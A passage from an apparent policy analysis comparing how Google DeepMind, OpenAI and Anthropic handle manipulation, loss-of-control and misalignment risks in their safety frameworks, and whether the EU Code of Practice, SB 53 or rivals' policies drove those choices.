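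Tentative language is also weak evidence, since a company can evidently write for the regulator and still hedge on manipulation and loss of control. Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", and it sets no tiers for it, although the Code requires them. It argues that monitoring after release may handle manipulation better than testing beforehand, much as it argued when it removed persuasion from its main policy in 2025. OpenAI sets three tiers for loss of control but calls those exploratory too, except where they concern AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind, however, set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, which goes further than hedging.

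Google DeepMind and OpenAI both eventually listed manipulation as a risk, but only Google DeepMind defined a capability threshold for it. OpenAI's document, published eight months later, has no such threshold. The Code can explain why both companies listed manipulation but not why Google DeepMind set a threshold, which supports the view that the threshold came from Google DeepMind's own research.

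OpenAI's compliance document has no equivalent of Google DeepMind's rule that a release may add little risk when rivals' models are poorly protected. Anthropic's older policies had something similar. According to Williams and Freund, from the second version onwards Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. That version dates from October 2024, almost a year before Google DeepMind published its rule. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's policy as part of the discussion that informed the Framework, so the rule more plausibly came from a rival than from either law.

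### The effect of having one document

Google DeepMind's Framework may look more driven by compliance than its rivals' main policies only because Google has no separate public document for the law. Anthropic and OpenAI do, so they can keep legal phrases out of their main policies. It is fairer to compare the Framework with everything a rival has published. On that basis, Google DeepMind publicly covered all four of the Code's risks in September 2025, OpenAI did so by May 2026, and Anthropic had announced coverage of three by December 2025. Google DeepMind still moved first, but its text looks much less unusual.

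This effect was weaker in September 2025 than it later became, because SB 53's duty to publish hadn't begun and Google could have kept a separate framework for the AI Office. Any legal content in version 3.0 is there partly because Google chose to have a single text, and that choice doesn't show that the law prompted each change.

The comparison group is also very small. Of the twelve companies in METR's survey, only two covered manipulation: Google DeepMind, one of seven signatories, and NVIDIA, one of five non-signatories. Companies chose whether to sign, and those that did may have already expected to find the Code easy to follow, so any difference between the groups could have existed before the Code.

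Meta didn't sign the Code, but it must still demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes. SB 53 also makes no exception for companies that didn't sign. Meta can copy from the same public documents as other developers, including METR's template, and Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If Meta added a manipulation threshold, it could be following Article 55, the Code or Google DeepMind.
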